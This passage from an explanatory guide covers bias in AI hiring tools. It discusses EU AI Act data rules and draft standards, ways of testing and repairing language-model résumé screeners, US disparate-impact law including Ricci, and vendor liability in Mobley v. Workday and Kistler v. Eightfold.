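| (g) | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | Corrections, with test results before and after |
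| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | Jobs with too few records from a group, and a plan to collect more |

The health program's mistake would fall under point (d), because its developer assumed that costs measured medical need. Point (f) emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. For example, if a screener rejects most applicants from a group, the employer will have few records of successful hires from that group, and the next version of the model will be trained on those records.

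Paragraph 3 requires data sets to be relevant to the system's purpose and "sufficiently representative". They must also be free of errors and gaps "to the best extent possible". The Commission's short summary of the article leaves out that qualification, but isn't legally binding. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the vendor intends the system to be used on. A vendor can meet these requirements with a combination of data sets, so a data set that under-represents older applicants may be acceptable if another makes up for it.

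Paragraph 4 requires data to reflect the place and setting where people will use the system, to the extent that the system's purpose calls for it. A vendor that trained a screener on American résumés should check that the screener handles Portuguese qualifications correctly before selling it in Portugal. Paragraph 5, on sensitive data, has moved to Article 4a. Paragraph 6 applies the requirements only to the testing data for high-risk systems that don't learn from data, such as a set of hand-written rules.

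Many existing tools may be exempt from these duties for some time. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, if a type of system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, vendors can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements. They lose this exemption if they significantly change its design. An employer that buys a hiring tool in 2028 should ask when the vendor first sold it and not assume that its training data met Article 10.

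### The unfinished European standards

Article 10 doesn't define "sufficiently representative"; European technical standards are meant to supply the detail. Vendors have a strong reason to follow these standards because, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains, the law will presume that a system complies if its developer followed a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal.

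Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026) reports that the Official Journal cited the first of these standards, on quality management, on 14 October 2026. The two that matter most for Article 10 were still in development in July, as Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) shows. One of them, prEN 18284, covers data sets and will define ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

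The other, prEN 18283, concerns bias, and its draft opened for public comment in October. Its scope, as described in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That wording is worrying because a company might leave an inconvenient disparity out of its specification, although equality law would still apply to the system's decisions. Napolitano argues that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power over what counts as fair.

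Public comments may have little effect on the first version. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies that write the standards, adopted a temporary measure that lets them skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation vote is positive, leaving the comments for the next version. If they do this with the bias standard, vendors could gain the legal presumption from a text whose faults critics had already identified. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

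Vendors can already consult two technical documents from 2024, one on data governance and one on treating unwanted bias. But *Standardised bias?* points out that neither is a standard, so a vendor that follows them should not expect the legal benefit of following a standard.

### When the training data belongs to someone else

Most of these checks require access to the training data, which an employer that uses a general language model to screen résumés doesn't have. The developer trains such a model on an enormous collection of text, then adjusts its behaviour in a stage called post-training, often using people's ratings of its answers. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of the training content, but readers can't tell from a list of sources how those texts describe women engineers or Black managers.

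An employer that fine-tunes the model, training it further on the employer's own examples, can still govern the data it adds. All the checks above apply to those examples. The set is often small, so a few unfair decisions can make up a large share of it.

Examples in the prompt need the same care as training data. Suppose the prompt includes four résumés to accept and four to reject, and all four rejected applicants took career breaks to raise children. The model may treat career breaks as a reason for rejection. The tester can move the career breaks to the accepted résumés and run the same applications again. If many decisions change, the examples are influencing the model in a way the employer didn't intend.

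Some systems also retrieve documents and add them to the prompt. If a screener looks up profiles of the company's ten best engineers and nine are men, it could repeat Amazon's mistake without any training. The employer should log which documents the system retrieved for each decision and check whether removing them changes the gap between groups. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must make sure any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative.

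For everything else, the employer depends on the vendor's documentation. It should ask which groups the vendor compared, on what task and with which version of the model. An assurance that the model doesn't use race is inadequate, because the model could still use proxies for race. An employer that turns a general AI system into a hiring tool may count as the vendor under the AI Act and have to meet Article 10.

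The European Union has strengthened such a company's right to information. The company and its model supplier must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If another company turns a supplier's system into a high-risk one, the supplier must also disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so an employer should read the terms of use before building on the system.

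Documentation about post-training would be especially valuable, because this stage seems able to change the direction of a model's bias. Gao and colleagues suggested that it explains why name gaps reversed between older and newer models. They also found that models which favoured Black names tended to favour women, which is consistent with a common cause. But the models differed in many other ways. Size may also matter, since in Meta's Llama family a small model had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while a bigger one released four months later had no clear racial gap.

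In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic asked models with different amounts of training on human feedback whether a law professor should let a student take a course, changing only the student's race. The largest model discriminated against Black students by about 3% when given the question alone. When the researchers also told it not to discriminate and had it reason first, it favoured Black students by about 7%. More training on human feedback tended to increase this overcorrection in the larger models.

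That experiment used one company's older models and an admissions question, so it doesn't show what caused the pattern in hiring. Some developers of open-weight models publish versions from before and after post-training. Researchers could run Gao and colleagues' matched applications through both versions and see whether the gap changes.

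## What to do when a test finds a gap

An employer that finds a gap should first check that the gap is real, then check whether the system predicts what it is meant to predict, and only then look for an alternative with a smaller disparity. The order matters legally in the United States, because an employer that reacts to the numbers alone may commit disparate treatment while trying to cure disparate impact.

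### Ruling out errors and chance

Suppose the software advanced 180 of 600 applicants from group A and 92 of 400 from group B, as in the earlier example, but 60 of the rejected applications from group B turn out to be duplicates. Removing the duplicates raises group B's rate from 23% to 27% (92 of 340) and the impact ratio from 0.77 to 0.90.

The tester has to look for duplicates equally hard in every group, or cleaning the data will become a way of making gaps disappear. It is safest to write down each correction, with the reason for it, before recalculating anything. A statistically significant gap that appears again in the next batch of applicants is very unlikely to be due to chance. While a large gap is under investigation, it makes sense for a person to read the applications the software rejects.

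### Checking that the system predicts good work

An employer usually proves business necessity by validating the test. The Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds of evidence. The employer can show that scores correlate with later performance, that the test is a representative sample of the work (a typing test for a typist), or that it measures a trait needed for the job.

The most practical way to validate an AI score is usually to check whether it predicts job performance. Suppose a company hires 100 salespeople without looking at their scores. A year later, 35 of the 50 with higher scores have met their sales targets, compared with 20 of the 50 with lower scores. The difference has a z of 3.0, so the score seems to predict sales. If the numbers had been 28 and 25, z would be only 0.6, and the company would have little evidence to defend a disparate impact. The company should also check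 each group separately, because a score that predicts sales well for men but hardly at all for women is a poor reason to reject women.

Many employers that use a general language model have no such records. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, designed a test that doesn't need them. For each of 186 job descriptions, they had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They made better versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and worse ones by removing one to three required ones. A valid screener should pick the better candidate in each pair. The screener could decline to choose, but that counted as a mistake.

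| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Correct, three apart | Share of all mistakes that favoured the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 92% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 65% |

The last column shows how the models failed. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than chance on close pairs, but nearly always because it declined to choose, which a recruiter can deal with. The smaller Llama model usually picked the wrong person. All of these models are now old, and newer and larger ones generally did better.

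In a second test, the candidates were equally qualified, and the right answer was to choose neither. Most of the models chose someone more than 10% of the time when the résumés signalled race or sex. When awards or memberships stated race or sex outright, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of cases and the other groups in 24% on average. When GPT-5 had to choose a candidate, it showed almost no difference between groups.

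Castleman and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient. On real résumés from Reddit, the models' criterion scores (the share of correct choices) fell by nine points on average. A more basic limit is that the test treats every qualification in the job description as relevant, so a model could get a perfect score by applying a diploma requirement like Duke Power's. Even when the test shows that a screener follows the job description, the employer still has to show that the qualifications in it are relevant to the job.

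A valid screener can still be unstable. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that models better at recognising competence did not necessarily keep the same decisions when only a résumé's presentation changed. Two simple keyword-matching methods changed only 4% and 5% of their decisions, but that doesn't mean they assess applicants better.

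### Why an alternative often exists

A company can sometimes reduce a disparity without giving up accuracy. Real models make many mistakes, and models with similar accuracy can make them about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. If a model were perfect and base rates differed, reducing the disparity would make it less accurate.

Two models can be equally accurate but have different impact ratios, as the invented screener from the chapter on measures shows. It judged 1,000 applicants from each group and was right about 76% of them. It advanced 500 people from group A and 300 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.60. Suppose a second model advances 60 fewer people from A and 60 more from B, and half of each 60 are good workers. It makes the same number of mistakes as the first, but its impact ratio is 360/440, or 0.82.

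The second model is worse for good workers in group A. It misses 36% of them, up from 30% with the first model, while the share it misses in group B falls from 30% to 20%. An employer that chooses the second model should at least know that it is giving up equal opportunity to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

### A proposed duty to search

Under the 1991 statute, the person who complains has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, want companies to search for one before they deploy a model. Developers already train and compare many versions to find the most accurate, so also comparing their disparities would often add little work. Black and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to call a model "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller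 disparity.

This has some legal support. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer had to show there was no acceptable alternative. But in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court described alternatives as something for the claimant to prove. Congress then adopted that structure, but defined an alternative according to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before a ruling it disliked, and the law on that day was unclear. Some courts have since considered alternatives at the business-necessity step anyway, as in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006).

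Courts also disagree about how effective an alternative must be. Some require it to be "equally effective", while the EEOC suggested in 2023 that "comparably effective" might be enough. Courts have rejected expensive alternatives, especially when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity, but an employer can't refuse an alternative merely because it involves some administrative cost.

A general duty to search for alternatives is still a proposal, although New York's insurance regulator already expects something similar of insurers. Black and colleagues would require a company to obtain data on group membership, measure disparities before and after deployment, search for alternatives, have a process for adopting them, and record why it stopped searching. They would expect more effort where the disparity is larger.

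Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to judge loan applicants, voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then tried every possible subset of the model's inputs, adjusted the model's settings, and found several models with smaller disparities whose performance fell within the original model's margin of uncertainty. Upstart declined to adopt the recommended approach, saying it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". By then it had already changed its model, after a process that took most of two years.

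The monitor's standard was reasonable, since Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty in its own model. But a difference in accuracy that falls within the margin may still be real, even if there is too little data to confirm it. Both sides would do better to agree before the search on how much accuracy the company can give up.

### What numbers can and cannot settle

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain why a court can't judge a rival model by its accuracy and disparity figures alone. A rule could select every new applicant and, from the employer's old records, only the people who turned out well. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no disparity among the new applicants, but it would be useless because it memorises the old outcomes and accepts everyone else.

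That example is absurd, but no clear line separates it from an ordinary model that fits old data too closely. Developers normally catch this by testing a model on data not used to build it, but by the time of a lawsuit, the claimant may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative as a model that a court can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate in future, with a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to use judgement, for instance by trusting a simple model more than a very complex one trained on the same few records.

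Which data to use depends on what is being decided. Suppose an employer chose between two models that looked identical during development, and the one it picked turned out to have the larger disparity. It seems fairer to judge whether the employer did something wrong using only what it could have known when it chose, but a court should use all the data now available to decide which model the employer should use next.

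Laufer and colleagues show that some loss of accuracy is mathematically unavoidable only for models that are already very accurate, which answers employers who might object that closing a gap must reduce accuracy. They measure usefulness as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, weighted by how serious a false positive is. With a weight of one, the invented screener scores 0.70 − 0.20, or 0.50. A rule that advanced all 800 good workers and 200 unsuitable members of group B would advance 500 people from each group and score 1 − 200/1,200, or 0.83. This defeats the argument that no usable alternative could exist, but it doesn't prove that one does, because no real screener could find all 800 good workers.

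Another possible excuse is that the search would take too much computing. Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is both fast and always exact. But a fast method can get as close to that model as anyone likes, at least for a company that knows everything about its applicants. Since the law requires only a less discriminatory alternative, the difficulty of finding the least discriminatory one is a weak defence.

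### Gains that vanish on new applicants

Searching many models for a smaller gap can produce an improvement that isn't real. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of seven percentage points, and the developer tests each on a different sample of 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B. Chance alone will typically move each measured gap by about three points, so the model with the smallest measured gap will appear to have none. The developer will choose that model, but its true gap will still be seven points when it is used on new applicants. Testing all the models on one sample usually reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

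Laufer and colleagues measured the problem on two public data sets. They retrained each type of model on random resamples of the training data, picked the one with the smallest gap out of 100 on a second set of people, and then measured it on a third:

| Data and model | Change in gap on new people | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Income data, decision tree | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) |
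| Income data, logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Income data, random forest | −1.0 point | +0.012 |
| German credit data, random forest | −0.6 points (not significant) | +0.003 (not significant) |

The income results held up, and the random forest became slightly more useful. On the credit data, which had far fewer records and a very small initial gap, no type of model improved reliably. On new people, the chosen model was the best of the 100 only 1% to 2% of the time, hardly better than picking at random.

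A developer should therefore set aside some records before searching for a less discriminatory model and use them only once, to test the final model. These results also suggest that courts should be careful about punishing a company for rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory, because even a company that searches honestly will often reject such a model.

### Estimating from outside what is achievable

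A rejected applicant can't run such a search without the employer's data and computers. Cen and colleagues propose that claimants estimate what was achievable instead of building a rival model.

Models can be plotted as points on a graph, with disparity on the horizontal axis and prediction error on the vertical axis. The best available compromises between the two form a curve called a Pareto frontier. If the employer's model lies well above the curve, a model with the same error and a smaller disparity must exist. Drawing the curve directly would require training many large models, which costs even more than training one alternative model.

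The researchers derived a formula for the curve's shape, with seven unknown constants. The claimant trains small models on a sample of the data, putting a different weight on reducing the disparity in each, and fits the constants to the results. The formula then predicts where the curve would lie for a model as large as the employer's. Seven small models could be enough, though more would be better. The employer would have to disclose a sample of its data, the size of its model and how much data the model was trained on, but not the model itself.

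The idea is promising, but the researchers tested it only on 10,000 invented people, and several different sets of constants fitted the results about equally well. A court might reasonably hesitate to find an employer liable based on such an extrapolation. For now, the method would probably be more useful for persuading a judge to order the employer to disclose more.

### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Effect | Cost |
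|---|---|---|
| Drop or change inputs | Upstart's monitor found several models with smaller disparities | Performance stayed within the monitor's margin; Upstart disputed this |
| Penalise the gap in training | On invented data, a larger penalty produced a smaller gap | Prediction error rose as the gap neared zero |
| Lower the cutoff for everyone | In the bell-curve example, the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.80 | The employer interviews a third of applicants instead of a tenth |
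| Edit the model's internal representations | Racial gaps of up to 11 points fell below 2.5 | Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | Gaps were below 2 points in simple tests but reached 11 in realistic ones | Almost none |

When a proxy adds little to the predictions, the natural repair is to change the model's inputs. Changing the outcome that the model predicts can also work. Black and colleagues cite a study of tax audits in which models that predicted how much money an audit would recover had a smaller disparate impact than models that predicted whether it would find fraud. The change needed no new data. Reweighing past records and calculating discrimination-free prices, both described earlier, are related methods.

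A developer can penalise a gap between groups by training the model to minimise its prediction error plus λ times the gap. A larger λ gives the gap more weight. The finished model doesn't need anyone's group as an input. However, Black and colleagues warn that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns that choosing among ordinary models does not.

Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, or to use different cutoffs for different groups, so an employer that changes a cutoff to close a gap has to change it for everyone. The ban covers employment tests, so it doesn't stop a social network from setting a separate removal threshold for each language.

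Karvonen and Marks tested both of the repairs for language models. Such a model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and the difference gave them a "direction" associated with race. While the model read a résumé, they moved its position along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

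v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the model's list of numbers, u is the direction and b is the midpoint. The researchers did the same for sex. The edit also worked when an applicant's college was the only clue to their likely race, and in settings without bias it changed overall acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model would have to ask the vendor to make it.

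Instructions are much easier to try, but they can stop working once the prompt describes a real company, as the chapter on matched applications explained. Asking three leading models of 2025 to reason before answering removed a racial gap of six to nine points, but telling them to accept only the top 10% brought it back.

These last two repairs stop a model from reacting to race or sex, so they suit an employer whose model failed a matched-pair test. They would do little about a gap caused by a long commute or a degree requirement.

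### How a repair can become disparate treatment

*Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about New Haven's discarded fire department exams, is the main reason for American employers to be careful. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, against 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates, and the gaps on the lieutenant's exam were at least as large. If the city had accepted the results, it couldn't have considered any Black candidate for the posts then open.

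The U.S. Supreme Court (2009) ruled five to four for the firefighters who had done well on the exams. It held that an employer may take a race-conscious action to avoid disparate impact only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Failing the four-fifths rule was far from enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. It lacked strong evidence of either. The company that wrote the exams had studied the two jobs in detail, and the city never asked for the technical report that could have supported the exams' validity.

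An employer that follows the steps in order therefore collects the evidence that New Haven lacked. The ruling also protects employers that accept their test results. According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, if the city had accepted the exam results and then been sued for disparate impact, it could have defended itself with strong evidence that discarding the results would have been disparate treatment.

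The Court said, however, that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Many lawyers and computer scientists hope that this covers a developer who compares the racial effects of several models before using any of them.

The argument for that reading is that nobody has yet earned a result that the employer could take away. Black and colleagues add that the developer isn't deciding anything about any individual because of race, and that the chosen model will apply the same rule to everyone. The statute also seems to require such comparisons, because an employer can't adopt a less discriminatory alternative without checking which practice has the smaller disparity.

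The argument against it is that a developer who picks one of two equally accurate models because it advances more Black applicants has still made a choice because of race. In *Ricci*, the Court looked at what New Haven did and gave no weight to its good intentions. The design stage is also hard to define for software. If an employer retrains its screener every month, each repair is both a new design and a response to last month's results. An employer that swaps models after people have applied, knowing who will gain and lose, looks much more like New Haven.

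The Office of Legal Counsel took the stricter view in June 2026, writing that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, choosing a model for its smaller racial disparity could be unlawful at any stage. But the office relied on *Callais*, which concerned decisions by governments, and on Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. Its position is also hard to reconcile with its own account of Title VII, under which an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. Adopting that alternative can't sensibly be discrimination when refusing it for no good reason is evidence of discrimination.

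The design-stage reading is better under current law, but an employer that relies on it runs a greater risk of a federal investigation than before 2025. It can reduce the risk by comparing disparities for every group, including White and male applicants, and by setting a limit on lost accuracy before it sees which group benefits. It should choose a model before applications arrive and record its job-related reasons. If a gap appears after people have received their results, the employer should normally let those results stand and use the repaired system for the next round, unless it has the strong evidence that *Ricci* requires.

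## Who is liable for a biased decision

A job applicant rejected by an AI agent can't sue the agent, because software owns nothing and has no standing in court. The lawsuit has to name a person or a company. In the older, legal sense, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf in a function delegated to it. A recruitment firm that picks interviewees for an employer is a legal agent, but the software the firm uses is not. The main American dispute is whether a company that sells hiring software can be a legal agent of the employers that use it.

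Organisations have already tried blaming the software. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot, which had given a customer wrong information about fares, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay. In May 2026 the US government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for cancelling humanities grants because of their viewpoint. Creel and Rynarzewska report in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* that the judge compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "the devil made me do it". Neither case concerned hiring, but an employer that blames its résumé screener can expect a similar response.

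### The deployer answers first

Employers have a legal duty not to discriminate, and buying a tool doesn't remove it. In a disparate-impact case, an employer can be liable even if it didn't know the tool was biased. The EEOC's first lawsuit over hiring software was against an employer, the tutoring company iTutorGroup. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. The case was unusually simple because the alleged rule used age directly.

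Ignorance is a better defence to disparate treatment than to disparate impact, because the employer can say it relied on the vendor in good faith. But a jury that disbelieves an employer's explanation may infer that it discriminated on purpose. Creel and Rynarzewska think this is dangerous for employers because more than eight in ten American adults worry about bias in AI hiring decisions. A survey can't show how jurors would decide after hearing the evidence. Still, an employer that checked the vendor's claims and kept a record will be easier to believe than one that trusted them without checking.

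Rejected applicants must normally file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 in states with their own enforcement agency, before they can sue under Title VII or the federal age discrimination law. They must still file even though the EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close all disparate-impact investigations. A former Amazon driver challenged that instruction and lost, partly because she could still sue Amazon herself.

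### Mobley v. Workday and the legal-agent theory

Derek Mobley sued the software vendor, Workday, instead of the employers. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software, and he says all of them rejected him. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard as a contractor. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Suing each employer would have meant more than 100 small cases, but they all used Workday's software.

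Mobley filed the case in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him rewrite it, and in July 2024 she allowed most of the disparate-impact claims to go ahead. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the theory of liability. The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and courts elsewhere had already held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to it. Lin found that rejecting applicants is such a function and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated it to Workday.

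Workday objected that it only sells software. Lin replied that liability under the statutes depends on the function an employer delegates, not on whether a person or a program carries it out. She compared the case with one from 1982 in which a pension administrator used mortality tables that gave women lower benefits. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

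Lin also described a gap that the theory fills, using the example of a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable if the vendor couldn't be.

The theory doesn't cover every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has taken part in the decision. The difficult cases will be tools in between, such as one that gives each applicant a "skills match" and leaves the employer to decide how to use it.

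Mobley lost several arguments. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has a disparate impact is not the same as intending it. He may refile those claims if evidence of intent emerges.

The court let Mobley's record of rejections support an inference of bias, which is enough at this stage but would be weak proof at trial. If an average qualified applicant had a 5% chance of an interview each time, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be 0.6%. With a 2% chance, it would be 13%. Even a very unlikely run of rejections doesn't show whether race, age, disability or something else caused it. To determine the cause, the court needs selection rates for many applicants.

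### The age collective and the 2026 rulings

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Unlike members of an ordinary class action, they have to opt in. Workday said it made no recommendations, but it had told the court that one of its tools rates applicants' skills as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought she could decide for everyone at once whether the system disadvantages older people.

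Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this step a low bar. Workday can ask the court to break up the group after both sides have exchanged evidence. The company had suggested that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people, but far fewer have joined. Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026) put the number in the thousands by April 2026.

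On 6 March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts, which cover Illinois, Florida and four other states, have held that only existing employees can. Workday also pointed out that Congress had considered amending the law to cover applicants but had not done so. Lin was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that applicants are covered, though it did not bind her, HR Dive (2026) reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, because an appeal would not end the case sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The age claim could therefore still fail on a later appeal, regardless of the evidence.

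On 22 June Lin allowed the claims under California law over jobs in other states to proceed. Workday had argued that this would extend the law beyond California's borders, but Lin answered that the alleged misconduct took place at its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday's liability doesn't depend on its customers' liability. Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a company that acts as an employer's legal agent is directly liable for its own conduct. California's 2025 rules on automated decisions follow the same principle.

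Lin also revived a disability claim by an applicant who has asthma and has survived cancer. The applicant alleges that the tools treat gaps in employment and signs of medical leave as proxies for poor health. After the March ruling, Bussing had doubted in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a screening tool could reveal such conditions. But the tool wouldn't have to identify the illness if it penalised the gap the illness caused. Lin threw out a new claim about Asian American applicants and one about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add them.

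None of these rulings found that Workday's tools are biased. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Workday denies the allegations, and told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That doesn't address the claim that the tools use proxies for those characteristics, which nobody has yet proved. At the start of September 2026, the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

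### Which bias tests stay secret

In late May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided that Workday could withhold its bias tests from the applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she found the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and the company had not given it to a regulator. Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege.

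Lawyers disagree about how far this privilege extends. Epstein Becker Green says the other side can still obtain factual data about how the tools perform, and PYMNTS mentions an article that says Workday had to hand over the historical data behind its audits. Maatman and colleagues, however, describe the test data itself as privileged. The most likely way to reconcile these accounts is that privilege protects the lawyers' selection of data but not the ordinary business records it came from, because an employer can't make its hiring records privileged by sending a copy to its lawyer.

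In a more serious setback for the applicants, Beeler held that Workday did not have to produce its customers' data, because the customers own it under their contracts with Workday (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The applicants therefore have to ask each employer separately, and some employers had already told them to ask Workday. After more than three years, the applicants were still trying to get the records they need to calculate selection rates by age. Beeler did order Workday to produce its own EEO-1 reports, because the company uses the same tools on its own applicants.

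The ruling also matters to employers that buy software. A vendor can advertise that it tests for bias but keep the results private, so a buyer should ask for the results before signing.

### Kistler v. Eightfold and consumer-report law

In January 2026 two Californian job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued another vendor, Eightfold, without claiming that its software was biased. They allege that Eightfold secretly collected information about applicants, such as social media profiles, location and internet activity, to score them. Eightfold gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how likely an applicant is to succeed, and *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* says that the company has over 100 customers, including Microsoft and Starbucks.

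The job seekers suing over an AI hiring tool rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers credit reports and also reports on applicants that employers use in hiring. An employer that uses such a report must tell the applicant, get their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The company that makes the report must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate and must investigate complaints. Kulp (2026), in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*, compares these requirements to the duty to explain a bad credit score.

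The applicants need to show only that the scores are "consumer reports" and that Eightfold did not follow these rules. The law firm Jones Walker notes that damages run from $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. For a million applicants, the minimum would be $100 million. A win would not show whether the scores were fair, but applicants could find out much more easily if they could see their own scores and the data behind them.

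Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. It argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). This argument is strong if the software only analyses what an applicant sent to the employer, but much weaker if Eightfold adds information from elsewhere. The two sides dispute whether it does. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 that the Act covers algorithmic scores for workers, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025, so the court will have to interpret the statute itself.

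The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by the start of September. ZwillGen, another law firm, expects that if the applicants win, employers too would have to treat the scores like background checks, getting applicants' permission before they are scored and notifying them before rejecting them.

### How companies divide the loss

An employer that loses a case will want the vendor to pay, but the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that an employer liable under Title VII has no right to make another responsible party contribute. The employer therefore needs an indemnity, a contract term in which the vendor promises to cover the employer's losses.

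Many software contracts offer much less than that. Epstein Becker Green warns of agreements that limit the vendor's liability to the subscription fees and contain no promise of legal compliance. Suppose an employer pays $200,000 a year for a screener, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If a lawsuit costs $1 million to defend and $3 million to settle, the employer bears $3.8 million of the $4 million total. Creel and Rynarzewska add that indemnities written before *Mobley* almost certainly don't address a vendor that is liable in its own right. Some require the customer to indemnify the vendor, which could leave an employer paying for a fault in software it could not inspect.

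A court may refuse to enforce even a generous indemnity. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court did not let a property company recover from its architect after settling claims that its flats were inaccessible to disabled people. The court reasoned that a company that could pass on the whole cost would have less reason to obey the law. The case concerned housing and disability law, but a court could apply the same reasoning to hiring. Employers should therefore also ask for test results, logs and a duty to cooperate in an investigation, which can prevent losses or help to defend a claim.

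In October 2026, Colorado was still taking comments on the detailed rules for the notices SB 26-189 will require. A contract signed before those rules are final should state which company has to supply each notice and who pays if one is missing.

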